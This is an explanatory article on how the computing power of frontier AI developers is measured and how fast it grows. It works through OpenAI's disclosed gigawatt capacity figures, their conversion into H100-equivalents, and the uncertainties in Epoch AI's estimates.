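# How fast frontier AI developers' computing power grows, compared with the AI industry as a whole

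## The units in which AI computing capacity is measured

Frontier AI developers are the companies, or divisions of larger companies, that train the most capable AI models. The five with the most computing power in 2025 and 2026 were probably OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, produces most public estimates of how much computing power each developer uses. All five depend on data centres full of AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic behind AI models. They use the chips to do research, train new models and run finished models for users (inference).

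Forecasters ask whether a leading developer's computing power is growing faster than that of the AI industry as a whole, partly because growth in computing power has been one of the main sources of progress in AI. They also ask because a developer that outgrows the industry takes a rising share of the world's chips. That share can't exceed 100%, so at some point the developer can grow only as fast as the industry makes and installs new chips.

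OpenAI has published its capacity in gigawatts of electricity, while estimates of the industry's total start from the chips that Nvidia and its competitors sell. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), said the company's "compute" had grown threefold a year and gave gigawatts as the evidence. But newer chips do more work per watt, so a company that triples its electrical capacity and uses the added capacity for newer chips more than triples its computing power.

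### From electricity to operations

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Facility power is the electrical draw of a whole data centre, including cooling and electrical losses. IT power is the peak draw of the computing equipment alone (chips, servers and networking). Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power. At a PUE of 1.4, every 100 MW of computing equipment needs another 40 MW for cooling and losses.

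Operators usually publish average PUE, the energy a site consumed over some period divided by the energy its IT equipment consumed. The relevant ratio for capacity is peak PUE, the site's maximum power draw divided by the maximum draw of its IT equipment. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a site. It expects peak PUE to be slightly above the average because hot days require more cooling. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025. The Uptime Institute, which surveys the industry, reports an average of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW or more, so a peak of 1.4 may be a little low for some operators.

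For example, Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws up to 700 watts by itself. Including its share of the rest of the server, the figure is 1,275 watts. Networking and other equipment add about 14%, bringing IT power per chip to 1,453 watts, based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At a PUE of 1.4, the site needs about 2,030 watts for each chip.

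A data centre with 140 MW of facility power has 100 MW of IT power, enough for about 68,800 H100s. Each H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations per second, so together they can perform at most about 1.36 × 10²⁰ per second.

A data centre needs more power for each chip than the chip's own rating. The H100 in this example is rated at 700 watts but needs almost three times that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives "roughly twice" the chip's rating as a general rule, which fits newer Nvidia servers better because they have less overhead per chip.

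### H100-equivalents

Nobody has much feel for 10²⁰ operations per second, and a bare count of chips treats weak ones and strong ones alike. Epoch AI therefore counts in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the peak 8-bit performance of a single H100:

computing power in H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of each chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

"8-bit" means that each number takes up only eight binary digits, which makes calculations faster but less precise. Epoch AI chose this format because it believes 8-bit formats are now common in both inference and training at the major labs. The operations must also be "dense", meaning that the chip does not skip zeros. Nvidia's data sheets normally list a figure twice as high (3,958 trillion for the H100), which applies only when the chip uses a technique for skipping zeros. Most work does not use this technique, so Epoch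 AI halves the figure.

For chips that cannot calculate in 8-bit formats, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit performance instead. Such a chip performing 500 trillion 16-bit operations per second would count as 500 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.25 H100e. Chips that support both formats usually do about twice as many operations per second in 8 bits as in 16, so a chip without an 8-bit mode gets roughly half the score of an otherwise similar chip with one. That is reasonable if developers mostly run 8-bit work, but it understates the chip's relative capacity for jobs that need 16 bits.

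Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. A TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s amount to 2.3 million H100e. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, is much weaker than an H100. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 139,000 H20s in the first quarter of 2024, or about 21,000 H100e.

H100e measures the theoretical peak performance of chips. Real workloads fall short of that peak by amounts that depend on memory, software and the connections between chips, and Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy. The shortfall affects a growth estimate only if newer chips reach a different fraction of their peak than older ones. If the fraction is the same in both years, it cancels when one year's capacity is divided by the other's.

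The last unit, fleet efficiency, is the number of H100e per megawatt of IT power, averaged over all the chips a developer uses. It is 688 for the H100s in the example. The GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, draws 2,090 watts of IT power and counts as 2.53 H100e. The same 100 MW would power about 47,800 GB200s, equivalent to 121,000 H100e. That is roughly 1,210 H100e per megawatt, 76% more than with H100s.

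### Whose capacity, and is it running?

The computing power a developer owns can differ greatly from what it uses. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use from cloud companies. Friar describes OpenAI's policy as "partnering rather than owning". Google owns an enormous amount of computing power but rents much of it to outside customers and uses some for other internal business, so Google DeepMind uses only part of Google's total.

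A developer's growth is measured by the computing power it uses. A chip counts as used if it is in operation and available to the developer, so a rented chip that sits idle for a night still counts. Use can shift quickly from one company to another. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis with about 280,000 H100e. The site is still listed under SpaceXAI in a table of owners but moves to Anthropic in a table of users, so Anthropic's computing power grows without any new construction.

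Capacity that a company has contracted for or announced also differs from capacity in operation. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reported that the company had secured more than 10 GW in the United States, over 3 GW of it in the previous 90 days. The 10 GW is a claim on future supply, so although it is more than five times the roughly 1.9 GW that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, the ratio does not measure growth over those four months. The same caution applies to the 10 GW of Nvidia systems that OpenAI and Nvidia announced, the first phase of which was planned for the second half of 2026.

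### Stocks, additions and the lag between them

A stock is all the computing power in place at a given date, while additions are what companies sell or install over a period. The two can grow at different rates. Suppose an industry begins a year with 10 units and adds 20, so its stock triples to 30. The next year, additions grow 2.5-fold to 50, and the stock grows about 2.7-fold to 80. The year after, additions again grow 2.5-fold, to 125, and the stock grows just under 2.6-fold to 205. As long as additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's annual growth falls towards 2.5-fold.

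These numbers are close to the real ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI also finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A developer's total capacity is a stock, so its growth should be compared with growth in the industry's stock. Comparing it with growth in the industry's additions would, on these figures, make the developer's lead look larger than it is.

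The deployment lag is the time between a vendor recording a chip's sale and the chip starting to run in a data centre. In between, the chip may be in storage, in transit or being installed. Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters. If the industry's stock of chips triples every year, a lag of one quarter means that about 76% of the chips sold so far are running (3 to the power −¼), and a lag of two quarters means about 58%. A steady lag therefore greatly affects estimates of a developer's share of the world's operating chips. It affects estimates of growth much less, because it reduces the operating stock by about the same proportion at the start and end of the period measured.

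### Growth factors and doubling times

The yearly growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year. If C₁ is the earlier value and C₂ the later one, then

g = (C₂ ÷ C₁)^(1/years)

and the doubling time in months is

12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. OpenAI's capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 gives (1.9 ÷ 0.2)^(1/2), or about 3.1× a year. Growth of 3× a year is a doubling every 7.6 months, and growth of 4× is a doubling every 6. The difference sounds modest until it compounds:

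| Yearly growth factor | Doubling time (months) | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12.0 | 4× |
| 2.5× | 9.1 | 6.3× |
| 3× | 7.6 | 9× |
| 4× | 6.0 | 16× |
| 5× | 5.2 | 25× |

The formula uses only the two end values, so an error in either one distorts the result. If the earlier value is 20% too low, the growth factor over one year comes out 25% too high, and the yearly growth factor over two years about 12% too high. An error that affects both values in the same proportion cancels. For example, mistaking facility power for IT power at both dates does not affect the calculated growth if the PUE has not changed, although both power values are wrong.

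### Splitting growth into power and efficiency

Computing power is IT power multiplied by fleet efficiency. The same therefore holds for their growth factors:

growth in computing power = growth in IT power × growth in fleet efficiency

If a developer has 100 MW of H100s and adds 200 MW of GB200s over a year, its IT power triples, while its computing power grows by a factor of 4.5, from 68,800 H100e to about 311,000. Computing power grows faster because the fleet's efficiency also rises by a factor of 1.5, from 688 H100e per megawatt to about 1,040. The GB200s are 1.76 times as efficient as the H100s, but the H100s are still in the fleet and lower the average. Multiplying the developer's power growth by the efficiency gain of the latest chip would therefore overstate the growth in its computing power.

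According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Those rates are about 2.3× and 3.3× a year, which implies that efficiency, or computing power per watt, grows about 1.4× a year. This estimate is rough, because different sites may hold the two records, and rounding the doubling times to whole months means the figure could be anywhere between 1.3× and 1.6×. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's power grows about 3× a year and its computing power about 4×, so the efficiency of its fleet would have to rise by about a third each year.

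Some writers use "effective compute" to mean electrical power adjusted for hardware efficiency. The term also has a stricter meaning, which is computing power multiplied by a measure of how efficiently algorithms use it. To avoid confusion, it is better to keep "effective compute" for the stricter meaning and call the hardware quantity "computing power". If a developer's computing power grows 4× in a year and better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result, its effective compute grows 8×. Gigawatts and chip counts do not measure algorithmic efficiency.

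## What OpenAI's gigawatt figures measure

In January 2026, Friar gave OpenAI's "compute" as 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. On these figures, the company's electrical capacity grew 3.0× in 2024 and 3.2× in 2025, averaging 3.1× a year.

Friar used the figures to argue that OpenAI's revenue follows its compute. Annual recurring revenue (sales at the current rate, scaled to a full year) rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, or about $10 billion per gigawatt each year. She added that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. Three years of figures are thin evidence for that claim, though it may be true. She also says that revenue pays for the next round of compute, so each affects the other. Revenue roughly kept pace with electricity use but grew more slowly than computing power. Epoch AI converts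 the gigawatts to roughly 100,000 H100e in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025, a 17-fold increase, while revenue grew about tenfold.

OpenAI had a reason to define capacity generously, because it had investors to persuade. Friar's post appeared in the middle of a huge funding round, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* pointed out. In April the company repeated the three figures in a memo to investors to show its lead over Anthropic, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. If OpenAI used the same generous definition for all three years, though, the levels would be too high but the growth rate would still be right.

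Friar did not say whether the gigawatts are IT power or facility power, whether they include the computers on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models, or what date in each year they describe. OpenAI's chart of the figures, which Epoch AI reproduced in May 2026, labels them "Ending GW" and the final bar "2025E", so they are year-end figures and the 1.9 GW was an estimate. The April memo still gave 1.9 GW more than three months after the year had ended, so either the estimate had held up or OpenAI had not revised it.

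### Rounding

A figure of 0.2 GW could be rounded from anything between 0.15 and 0.25 GW, an error of up to 25% in either direction. The same 0.05 GW is a much smaller share of the 2025 figure. The table shows how far rounding alone could move the growth factors.

| Period | Growth as disclosed | Lowest possible | Highest possible | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.0× | 2.2× | 4.3× | 2.5× to 3.6× |
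| 2025 | 3.2× | 2.8× | 3.5× | 3.0× to 3.4× |
| Both years, per year | 3.1× | 2.7× | 3.6× | 2.8× to 3.4× |

The lowest value for 2024 is 0.55 ÷ 0.25 and the highest is 0.65 ÷ 0.15. Either would require both figures to have the largest possible rounding error, in opposite directions. Epoch AI therefore assumes that small rounding errors are more likely than large ones and that errors in different years are independent. The last column is based on these assumptions.

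An error in the 2024 figure pushes the two growth factors in opposite directions. If OpenAI actually had 0.65 GW at the end of 2024, its capacity grew 3.25× that year and 2.9× the next, so the apparent rise from 3.0× to 3.2× isn't evidence that growth sped up. Epoch AI also measured the bars in OpenAI's chart, in case they were more precise than the printed labels, but the bars matched the rounded numbers.

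### IT power or facility power

If the 1.9 GW is facility power and the data centres have a PUE of 1.4, the computing equipment draws only 1.36 GW, 29% less. In its May article, Epoch AI wrote that this reading would lower its estimate of OpenAI's computing power by up to about 30%. Its later model allows for any PUE from 1.1 to 1.7, which would mean a reduction of 9% to 41%.

Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that OpenAI's gigawatt figures measure IT power rather than total facility power. This is because technology companies more often quote IT power, and because the facility reading implies surprisingly few chips and fits less well with a separate estimate based on what OpenAI pays for cloud services. The convention is weak evidence by itself, since people also read such figures as facility power. For instance, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by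 2027* treats the 1.4 GW rating of SpaceXAI's data centres as facility power and calculates that about 1.17 GW is left for IT equipment at a PUE of 1.2. The chip count is better evidence because it does not depend on guessing how OpenAI uses a word, but the spending estimate behind it has a wide margin of error.

Epoch AI also allows for OpenAI's own total being anywhere from 10% too high to 20% too low. With all these uncertainties included, its model puts OpenAI's IT power at the end of 2025 at 1.95 GW, with a 90% range of 1.44 to 2.29 GW.

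That is a wide range for the level of power. The growth factor is more reliable, because the same percentage error in every year cancels out as long as the PUE stays the same. But if all the figures are facility power and OpenAI's newer sites lowered its average PUE from 1.4 to 1.2 during 2025, IT power would have grown from 0.43 to 1.58 GW, or 3.7×.

A change of definition between the two years would cause a larger error. If the 2024 figure were IT power and the 2025 figure were facility power at a PUE of 1.4, IT power would have grown only 2.3×. If the definitions were reversed, it would have grown 4.4×.

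OpenAI published the three numbers side by side in one chart, so it is unlikely to have switched definitions outright between them. A gradual drift seems more plausible. Friar wrote that the company depended on a single compute provider three years earlier and now uses several. If OpenAI adds up the capacity that each provider quotes, and some quote IT power while others quote facility power, the meaning of the total would shift as the mix of providers changed. OpenAI hasn't explained how it calculates the total, so any estimate of the drift would be a guess.

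### OpenAI models on Microsoft's computers

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service, and also uses them in its own products, such as the Bing search engine. OpenAI does not control the computers that run its models for these purposes.

Epoch AI thinks the gigawatt figures probably leave out this capacity. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for it and booked only 20% of the revenue from it. OpenAI may also have been unable to move the machines to other work, such as research. It would be odd for a finance chief to count capacity that her company neither pays for nor directs. Still, including it would have made OpenAI look bigger to investors, and Friar's wording does not rule that out.

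Nobody outside the two companies knows how large this capacity is. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that including it would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, and by 50% at most. It based the estimate on OpenAI's revenue and the share of its compute that goes to inference. By September, Epoch AI was describing 25% as a high estimate. An increase of 25% on 1.9 GW would be a little under 0.5 GW, and 50% would be 0.95 GW.

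Leaked figures for payments between OpenAI and Microsoft don't narrow this down much. Each company paid the other a share of its revenue, according to The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*. The leaked figures show only what Microsoft kept after paying OpenAI its share, so they don't show how much Microsoft earned by running OpenAI's models.

For growth, the size of this capacity matters less than whether its share changed. If m is the Microsoft-run capacity as a fraction of OpenAI's own, then

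growth of the combined capacity = growth of OpenAI's own capacity × (1 + m at the end) ÷ (1 + m at the start)

If m was 25% at the end of both 2024 and 2025, the combined capacity grew 3.2×, the same as OpenAI's own. If m rose from 10% to 25%, the combined capacity grew 3.6×, and if m fell from 50% to 25%, it grew 2.6×. m could fall if customers moved from Azure to OpenAI's own service. OpenAI would then need more capacity to serve people whom Microsoft had been serving, so part of its growth would be a transfer from Microsoft.

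OpenAI's own capacity is the better measure of what the company can put into training, research and its own products, while the combined capacity is the better measure of how much of the world's computing power runs OpenAI's models.

The case for counting Microsoft's machines as OpenAI's has weakened since the disclosure. Epoch AI reports that after the companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, OpenAI stopped receiving any share of the revenue from models that Microsoft runs. Amazon has also begun to offer OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, which raises the same question about whether to count Amazon's machines.

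### Capacity, average capacity and electricity used

OpenAI reached 1.9 GW only at the end of 2025. If its capacity grew at a steady percentage rate within each year, it averaged about 0.36 GW in 2024 and 1.13 GW in 2025. That is a 3.1× increase, almost the same as the increase in year-end capacity.

Data centres tend to open in large blocks, however, so average capacity depends heavily on the opening dates. Suppose capacity rose evenly through 2024, averaging 0.4 GW, and all the new capacity of 2025 started up on one day. If that day were 1 April, the 2025 average would be 1.58 GW, 3.9 times the 2024 average. If it were 1 October, the 2025 average would be 0.93 GW, 2.3 times the 2024 average. Year-end capacity would grow 3.2× in both cases.

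The electricity that the equipment consumes depends on one more thing, which is how hard it runs:

electricity used = average capacity × hours in the year × average fraction of peak draw

With an average capacity of 1.13 GW, OpenAI's computing equipment would have used about 6.9 terawatt-hours in 2025 if it drew 70% of its peak power on average. If it drew 60% in 2024, its electricity use would have grown 3.6× while average capacity grew 3.1×. These percentages are only illustrations, but the share of peak power drawn probably does change, since Friar wrote that capacity is sometimes ahead of usage and sometimes behind it.

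Year-end capacity is the figure to compare with the industry's stock of chips. A yearly cloud bill more closely reflects average capacity over the year, so checking the gigawatts against spending requires converting between year-end and average capacity.

### Figures for 2026

OpenAI has published several larger numbers since January 2026, but none of them continues the series. The 10 GW that OpenAI reported in April is capacity under contract (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule*, 2026). Of that, 2 GW came from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. Kim reports that OpenAI claimed in the April memo to have "identified" over 8 GW, which also refers to future supply.

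Later deals are similar. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). In November the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 MW of AMD-based capacity in a six-year deal (Dina 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

The figure that comes closest to measuring operating capacity covers only one site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* estimated in April 2026 that the campus in Abilene, Texas, was running at 0.6 GW, as much as OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2024. Adding this to the 1.9 GW could count some capacity twice, because that total may already include part of Abilene.

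A prospectus from OpenAI could settle some of these questions. The company has filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the listing won't happen in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Even a public filing might not help, because Anthropic's describes the kinds of chips the company uses but doesn't give its capacity in gigawatts.

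## Converting gigawatts into computing power

The same 1.9 GW of IT power can hold very different amounts of computing power. It would run about 650,000 H100e if every chip were an A100, Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100, and about 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200. Developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have, so Epoch AI infers OpenAI's from what Nvidia was selling at the time. Its model repeats five steps for each year:

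1. Take the IT power that OpenAI added during the year.
2. Divide it among chip generations in proportion to Nvidia's sales, measured by power and shifted by the deployment lag.
3. Divide each generation's power by the IT watts that one chip needs, which gives the number of chips.
4. Multiply the number of chips by the H100e of each.
5. Add the result to the chips kept from earlier years.

The second step measures sales by power because newer chips draw more power per chip. Suppose OpenAI adds 100 MW in a year when Nvidia sells a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million A100s that need 1,000 watts each. Half the chips sold are H100s, but they account for 60% of the power. The model would therefore assign OpenAI 60 MW of H100s and 40 MW of A100s.

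### Computing power per megawatt

Epoch AI finds the IT watts per chip for every generation as in the earlier H100 example. It divides the power of the most common server by the number of chips inside and multiplies by an overhead factor of 1.14 for IT equipment outside the server. A GB200 rack with 72 chips, for instance, draws 132 kW, or 1,833 watts per chip before the overhead. The computing power of each megawatt follows:

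H100e per MW = 1,000,000 × H100e per chip ÷ (server watts per chip × 1.14)

| Chip | Server watts per chip | IT watts per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 812.5 | 926 | 0.32 | 340 |
| H100, H200 | 1,275 | 1,453 | 1.00 | 688 |
| GB200 | 1,833 | 2,090 | 2.53 | 1,210 |
| GB300 | 1,944 | 2,216 | 2.53 | 1,140 |

The A100's value in H100e comes from Nvidia's rating of 624 trillion dense 8-bit integer operations per second. The GB300's value comes from Epoch AI, which counts 110,000 GB300s in a SpaceXAI cluster as 278,000 H100e.

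The GB300 is newer than the GB200 but provides about 6% fewer H100e per megawatt because it draws more power for the same peak 8-bit performance. Its main improvements are in other areas, including memory (about 100 GB more per chip), which H100e doesn't measure.

The name "GB200" can also cause a factor-of-two error. Strictly, it refers to a module containing two AI processors, while the figures in the table are for one processor. Epoch AI finds that companies announcing 50,000 GB200s in these racks usually mean 50,000 processors.

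The overhead factor is the weakest of these inputs. It comes from Nvidia's reference design for a large GB200 installation, and Epoch AI applies it to every chip generation. If the true factor were 1.25 for every generation, each would deliver about 9% less computing power per megawatt, and OpenAI's growth would stay the same. If it were 1.25 for the older chips and 1.14 for Blackwell, OpenAI's computing power would have grown about 6% more in 2025 than the model implies, because the fleet would have started the year with less computing power.

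### Which chips OpenAI added

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but doesn't regularly report how many chips of each type it sells. Epoch AI estimates those numbers by splitting Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products among the chip types, based on the company's comments to investors, and dividing each part by an estimated price. For 2025, it assumes a price of $22,000 to $30,000 for Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200) and $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200.

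At the middle of those ranges, $1,000 of revenue corresponds to about 57 watts of Hopper chips or 56 watts of GB200s. A generation's share of Nvidia's revenue therefore closely approximates its share of the power. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025, about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. In the following quarter, it made up nearly 70% of revenue from data-centre computing products.

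Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's revenue method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so it probably counts too few Blackwells. Using Huang's counts instead would raise Blackwell's share of the power added in 2025 from, say, 70% to 75%, but would raise OpenAI's total by only about 2%.

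A larger uncertainty is whether OpenAI's purchases resemble those of Nvidia's other customers. Epoch AI assumes they do, for two reasons. First, OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips, and its agreements to use chips from AMD, Amazon and Broadcom probably had little effect before 2026. Second, OpenAI reportedly rents most of its capacity on long contracts, and SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, describes five years as typical. On a five-year contract, a chip that OpenAI started renting in 2023 would still be in its fleet at the end of 2025, and each year's added capacity would consist mostly of chips that had recently gone on sale. Epoch AI leaves out the weaker versions that Nvidia made for China when it calculates Nvidia's mix of chips.

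These reasons suggest that OpenAI added recent chips, but they don't show that its split between Hopper and Blackwell matched Nvidia's. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e, and OpenAI was using at most about 13% of that. A customer of that size could have received far more or far less than its share of Blackwells without changing Nvidia's overall mix much. OpenAI's cloud providers might have given it the newest chips first because it was such an important customer, or they might have filled its orders with Hoppers while they dealt with the overheating that reportedly delayed many GB200 installations in early 2025.

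OpenAI may also have replaced some old chips with new ones, which the disclosed gigawatts would not show because they give only the net change in capacity. If about 100 MW of the 2023 fleet consisted of A100s and OpenAI had replaced them all with GB200s by the end of 2025, its total computing power would be about 87,000 H100e (5%) higher.

### The calculation for 2025

OpenAI had 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW a year later, so it added 1.3 GW. Suppose 30% of this power went to Hopper chips and 70% to GB200s. This split is illustrative but close to the one the model implies.

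- Hopper: 390 MW × 688 H100e per MW = about 268,000 H100e
- Blackwell: 910 MW × 1,210 H100e per MW = about 1,101,000 H100e

The additions come to about 1.37 million H100e. With the 386,000 already in place, the total is about 1.76 million, within 1% of the 1.74 million that Epoch AI's full model gives.

Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's computing power provides a check on the 70%. It uses OpenAI's mix of chips at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI put at about 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell. Each Hopper draws less power than a Blackwell, so the two generations would have used almost equal shares of the electricity. Subtracting roughly 0.1 GW for A100s leaves 1.8 GW, of which Blackwells would have drawn about 0.89 GW, equal to 68% of the power OpenAI added during the year.

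The same approach explains the earlier years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, or 515 per megawatt, which is what a fleet would deliver if A100s and H100s each drew half its power. OpenAI added 400 MW in 2024, which would come to 275,000 H100e if it all went to Hopper chips at 688 H100e per megawatt. The model's figure is 283,000, mainly because its central estimate of OpenAI's IT power is slightly above the disclosed figure.

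Put together, these assumptions give the following fleet for the end of 2025:

| Generation | IT power | Number of chips | H100e | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 100 MW | 108,000 | 34,000 | 2% |
| Hopper | 890 MW | 612,000 | 612,000 | 35% |
| Blackwell | 910 MW | 435,000 | 1,100,000 | 63% |
| Total | 1,900 MW | 1.16 million | 1.75 million | 100% |

On these figures, Blackwell made up 38% of the chips, 48% of the power and 63% of the computing power. Counting chips would miss much of the growth in computing power, because the number of chips grew about 2.6× in 2025, while IT power grew 3.2× and computing power about 4.5×.

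Including GB300s would lower the total by about 1% if they drew a third of OpenAI's Blackwell power at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the B300, the processor in the GB300, came to account for most of the computing power that Nvidia sold. But Nvidia began selling it only in mid-2025, and because of the deployment lag, many of those chips did not start operating until 2026.

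### How uncertain the result is

Epoch AI's central estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Its central estimate for the end of 2024 is 386,000, and a nearly identical run of the model gives a range of 276,000 to 485,000. The estimates have changed little since May 2026, when an earlier version gave about 100,000 for 2023, 400,000 for 2024 and 1.7 million for 2025.

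The ranges come from a Monte Carlo model, a method that Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes. Epoch AI specifies a range for each uncertain input and how likely the values within it are. A computer draws a random value for every input, calculates OpenAI's computing power from those values, and repeats the process many times. The middle result is the central estimate, and the 90% range leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results.

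This method turns assumptions about the inputs into a range for the result. It doesn't make those assumptions more accurate, and Epoch AI acknowledges that some involve guesswork. The range also excludes possibilities left out of the model. For example, the draws vary the time between Nvidia's sale of the chips and OpenAI's use of them, but they always base OpenAI's mix of chips on Nvidia's sales.

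Changing one input at a time shows roughly which inputs matter most. The last row of the table uses an illustrative range for Blackwell's share, while the other rows use Epoch AI's 90% ranges.

| Input | Range | Effect on the 2025 total |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for IT or facility power | 0.73 to 1.05 | −26% to +6% |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own total | 0.90 to 1.20 | −13% to +15% |
| Overhead outside the servers | 1.00 to 1.35 | +14% to −16% |
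| Rounding of the 1.9 GW | ±34 MW | ±2% |
| Blackwell's share of the 2025 additions | 50% to 85% | −8% to +6% |

The small chance that OpenAI's gigawatt figures measure facility power explains much of the lower end of the range. Overhead and the accuracy of OpenAI's total are also uncertain, and each could change the estimate by about 15% in either direction.

The deployment lag has a modest effect on the estimate of computing power. A longer lag means that the chips entering service in 2025 came from earlier sales, which included fewer Blackwells. Epoch AI writes that uncertainty about the lag could multiply the fleet's efficiency by anything from 0.83 to 1.16. The lag alone can't explain the upper figure, because even if every chip that OpenAI added in 2025 had been a GB200, its computing power would have been only about 12% above the central estimate. Epoch AI's range probably also includes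 uncertainty in the overhead factor.

Errors that affect both years equally don't change the growth factor, but an error in the mix of chips does, because Blackwell entered the fleet only in 2025. If Blackwell made up 50% of that year's additions, OpenAI's computing power grew 4.2×, and if it made up 85%, 4.8×. The extremes are 3.3×, if OpenAI added only Hoppers, and 5.1×, if it added only GB200s.

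Most of the errors that would make the 2024 figure too high would also make the 2025 figure too high. Pairing the lowest published estimate for one year with the highest for the other therefore gives far too wide a range for growth, from 2.6× to 7.9×.

### Growth from power and growth from efficiency

Dividing the central estimates by the disclosed gigawatts gives a fleet efficiency of 515 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2023, 643 at the end of 2024 and 917 at the end of 2025. OpenAI's growth then splits as follows:

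| Period | Growth in power | Growth in fleet efficiency | Growth in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.0× | 1.25× | 3.7× |
| 2025 | 3.2× | 1.43× | 4.5× |
| Both years, per year | 3.1× | 1.33× | 4.1× |

Epoch AI describes this as a quadrupling in both years. That is accurate as a round figure, but by the model's central estimates growth was faster in 2025. Most of the difference comes from the arrival of Blackwell, since growth in power hardly changed. Measured in logarithms, which allow multiplied factors to be added, power contributed about four-fifths of the growth over the two years and efficiency contributed the rest.

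A fleet's efficiency depends on its mix of old and new chips, so it can rise faster or slower than that of the newest chip. In 2024, the best chip that OpenAI was adding in large numbers was still a Hopper, with the same 688 H100e per megawatt as the year before. But fleet efficiency rose 25% because the new Hoppers outnumbered the old A100s by a growing margin. In 2025, the best chip became the GB200, which was 76% more efficient than the Hopper, but fleet efficiency rose 43% because the Hoppers remained in use.

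The speed of expansion determines how quickly new chips raise the average. If a fleet's power grows by a factor g over a year and no chips leave it, then

efficiency at the end = [efficiency at the start + (g − 1) × efficiency of the additions] ÷ g

The share of power that goes to chips less than a year old is (g − 1) ÷ g. The table applies both formulas to a fleet that starts at 643 H100e per megawatt, as OpenAI's did in 2025. The fleet then adds the same 30:70 mix of Hopper and GB200 chips, which averages 1,053 H100e per megawatt.

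| Growth in power | Power going to chips under a year old | Fleet efficiency at the end (H100e per MW) | Growth in fleet efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 33% | 780 | 1.21× |
| 2× | 50% | 848 | 1.32× |
| 3.2× | 68% | 924 | 1.44× |

A developer that expands faster than its competitors therefore has a newer and more efficient fleet, even if everyone buys the same chips. This widens its lead in computing power while it is pulling ahead, but the efficiency advantage eventually levels off. If the chips being added improve by a third every year, a fleet that triples its electrical power each year settles at about 89% of the efficiency of its latest additions, while one that grows 1.5× a year settles at about 67%. From then on, the efficiency of both fleets improves by a third a year. The faster-growing fleet stays more efficient as long as it keeps expanding faster, but its efficiency no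 longer improves faster than the other's.

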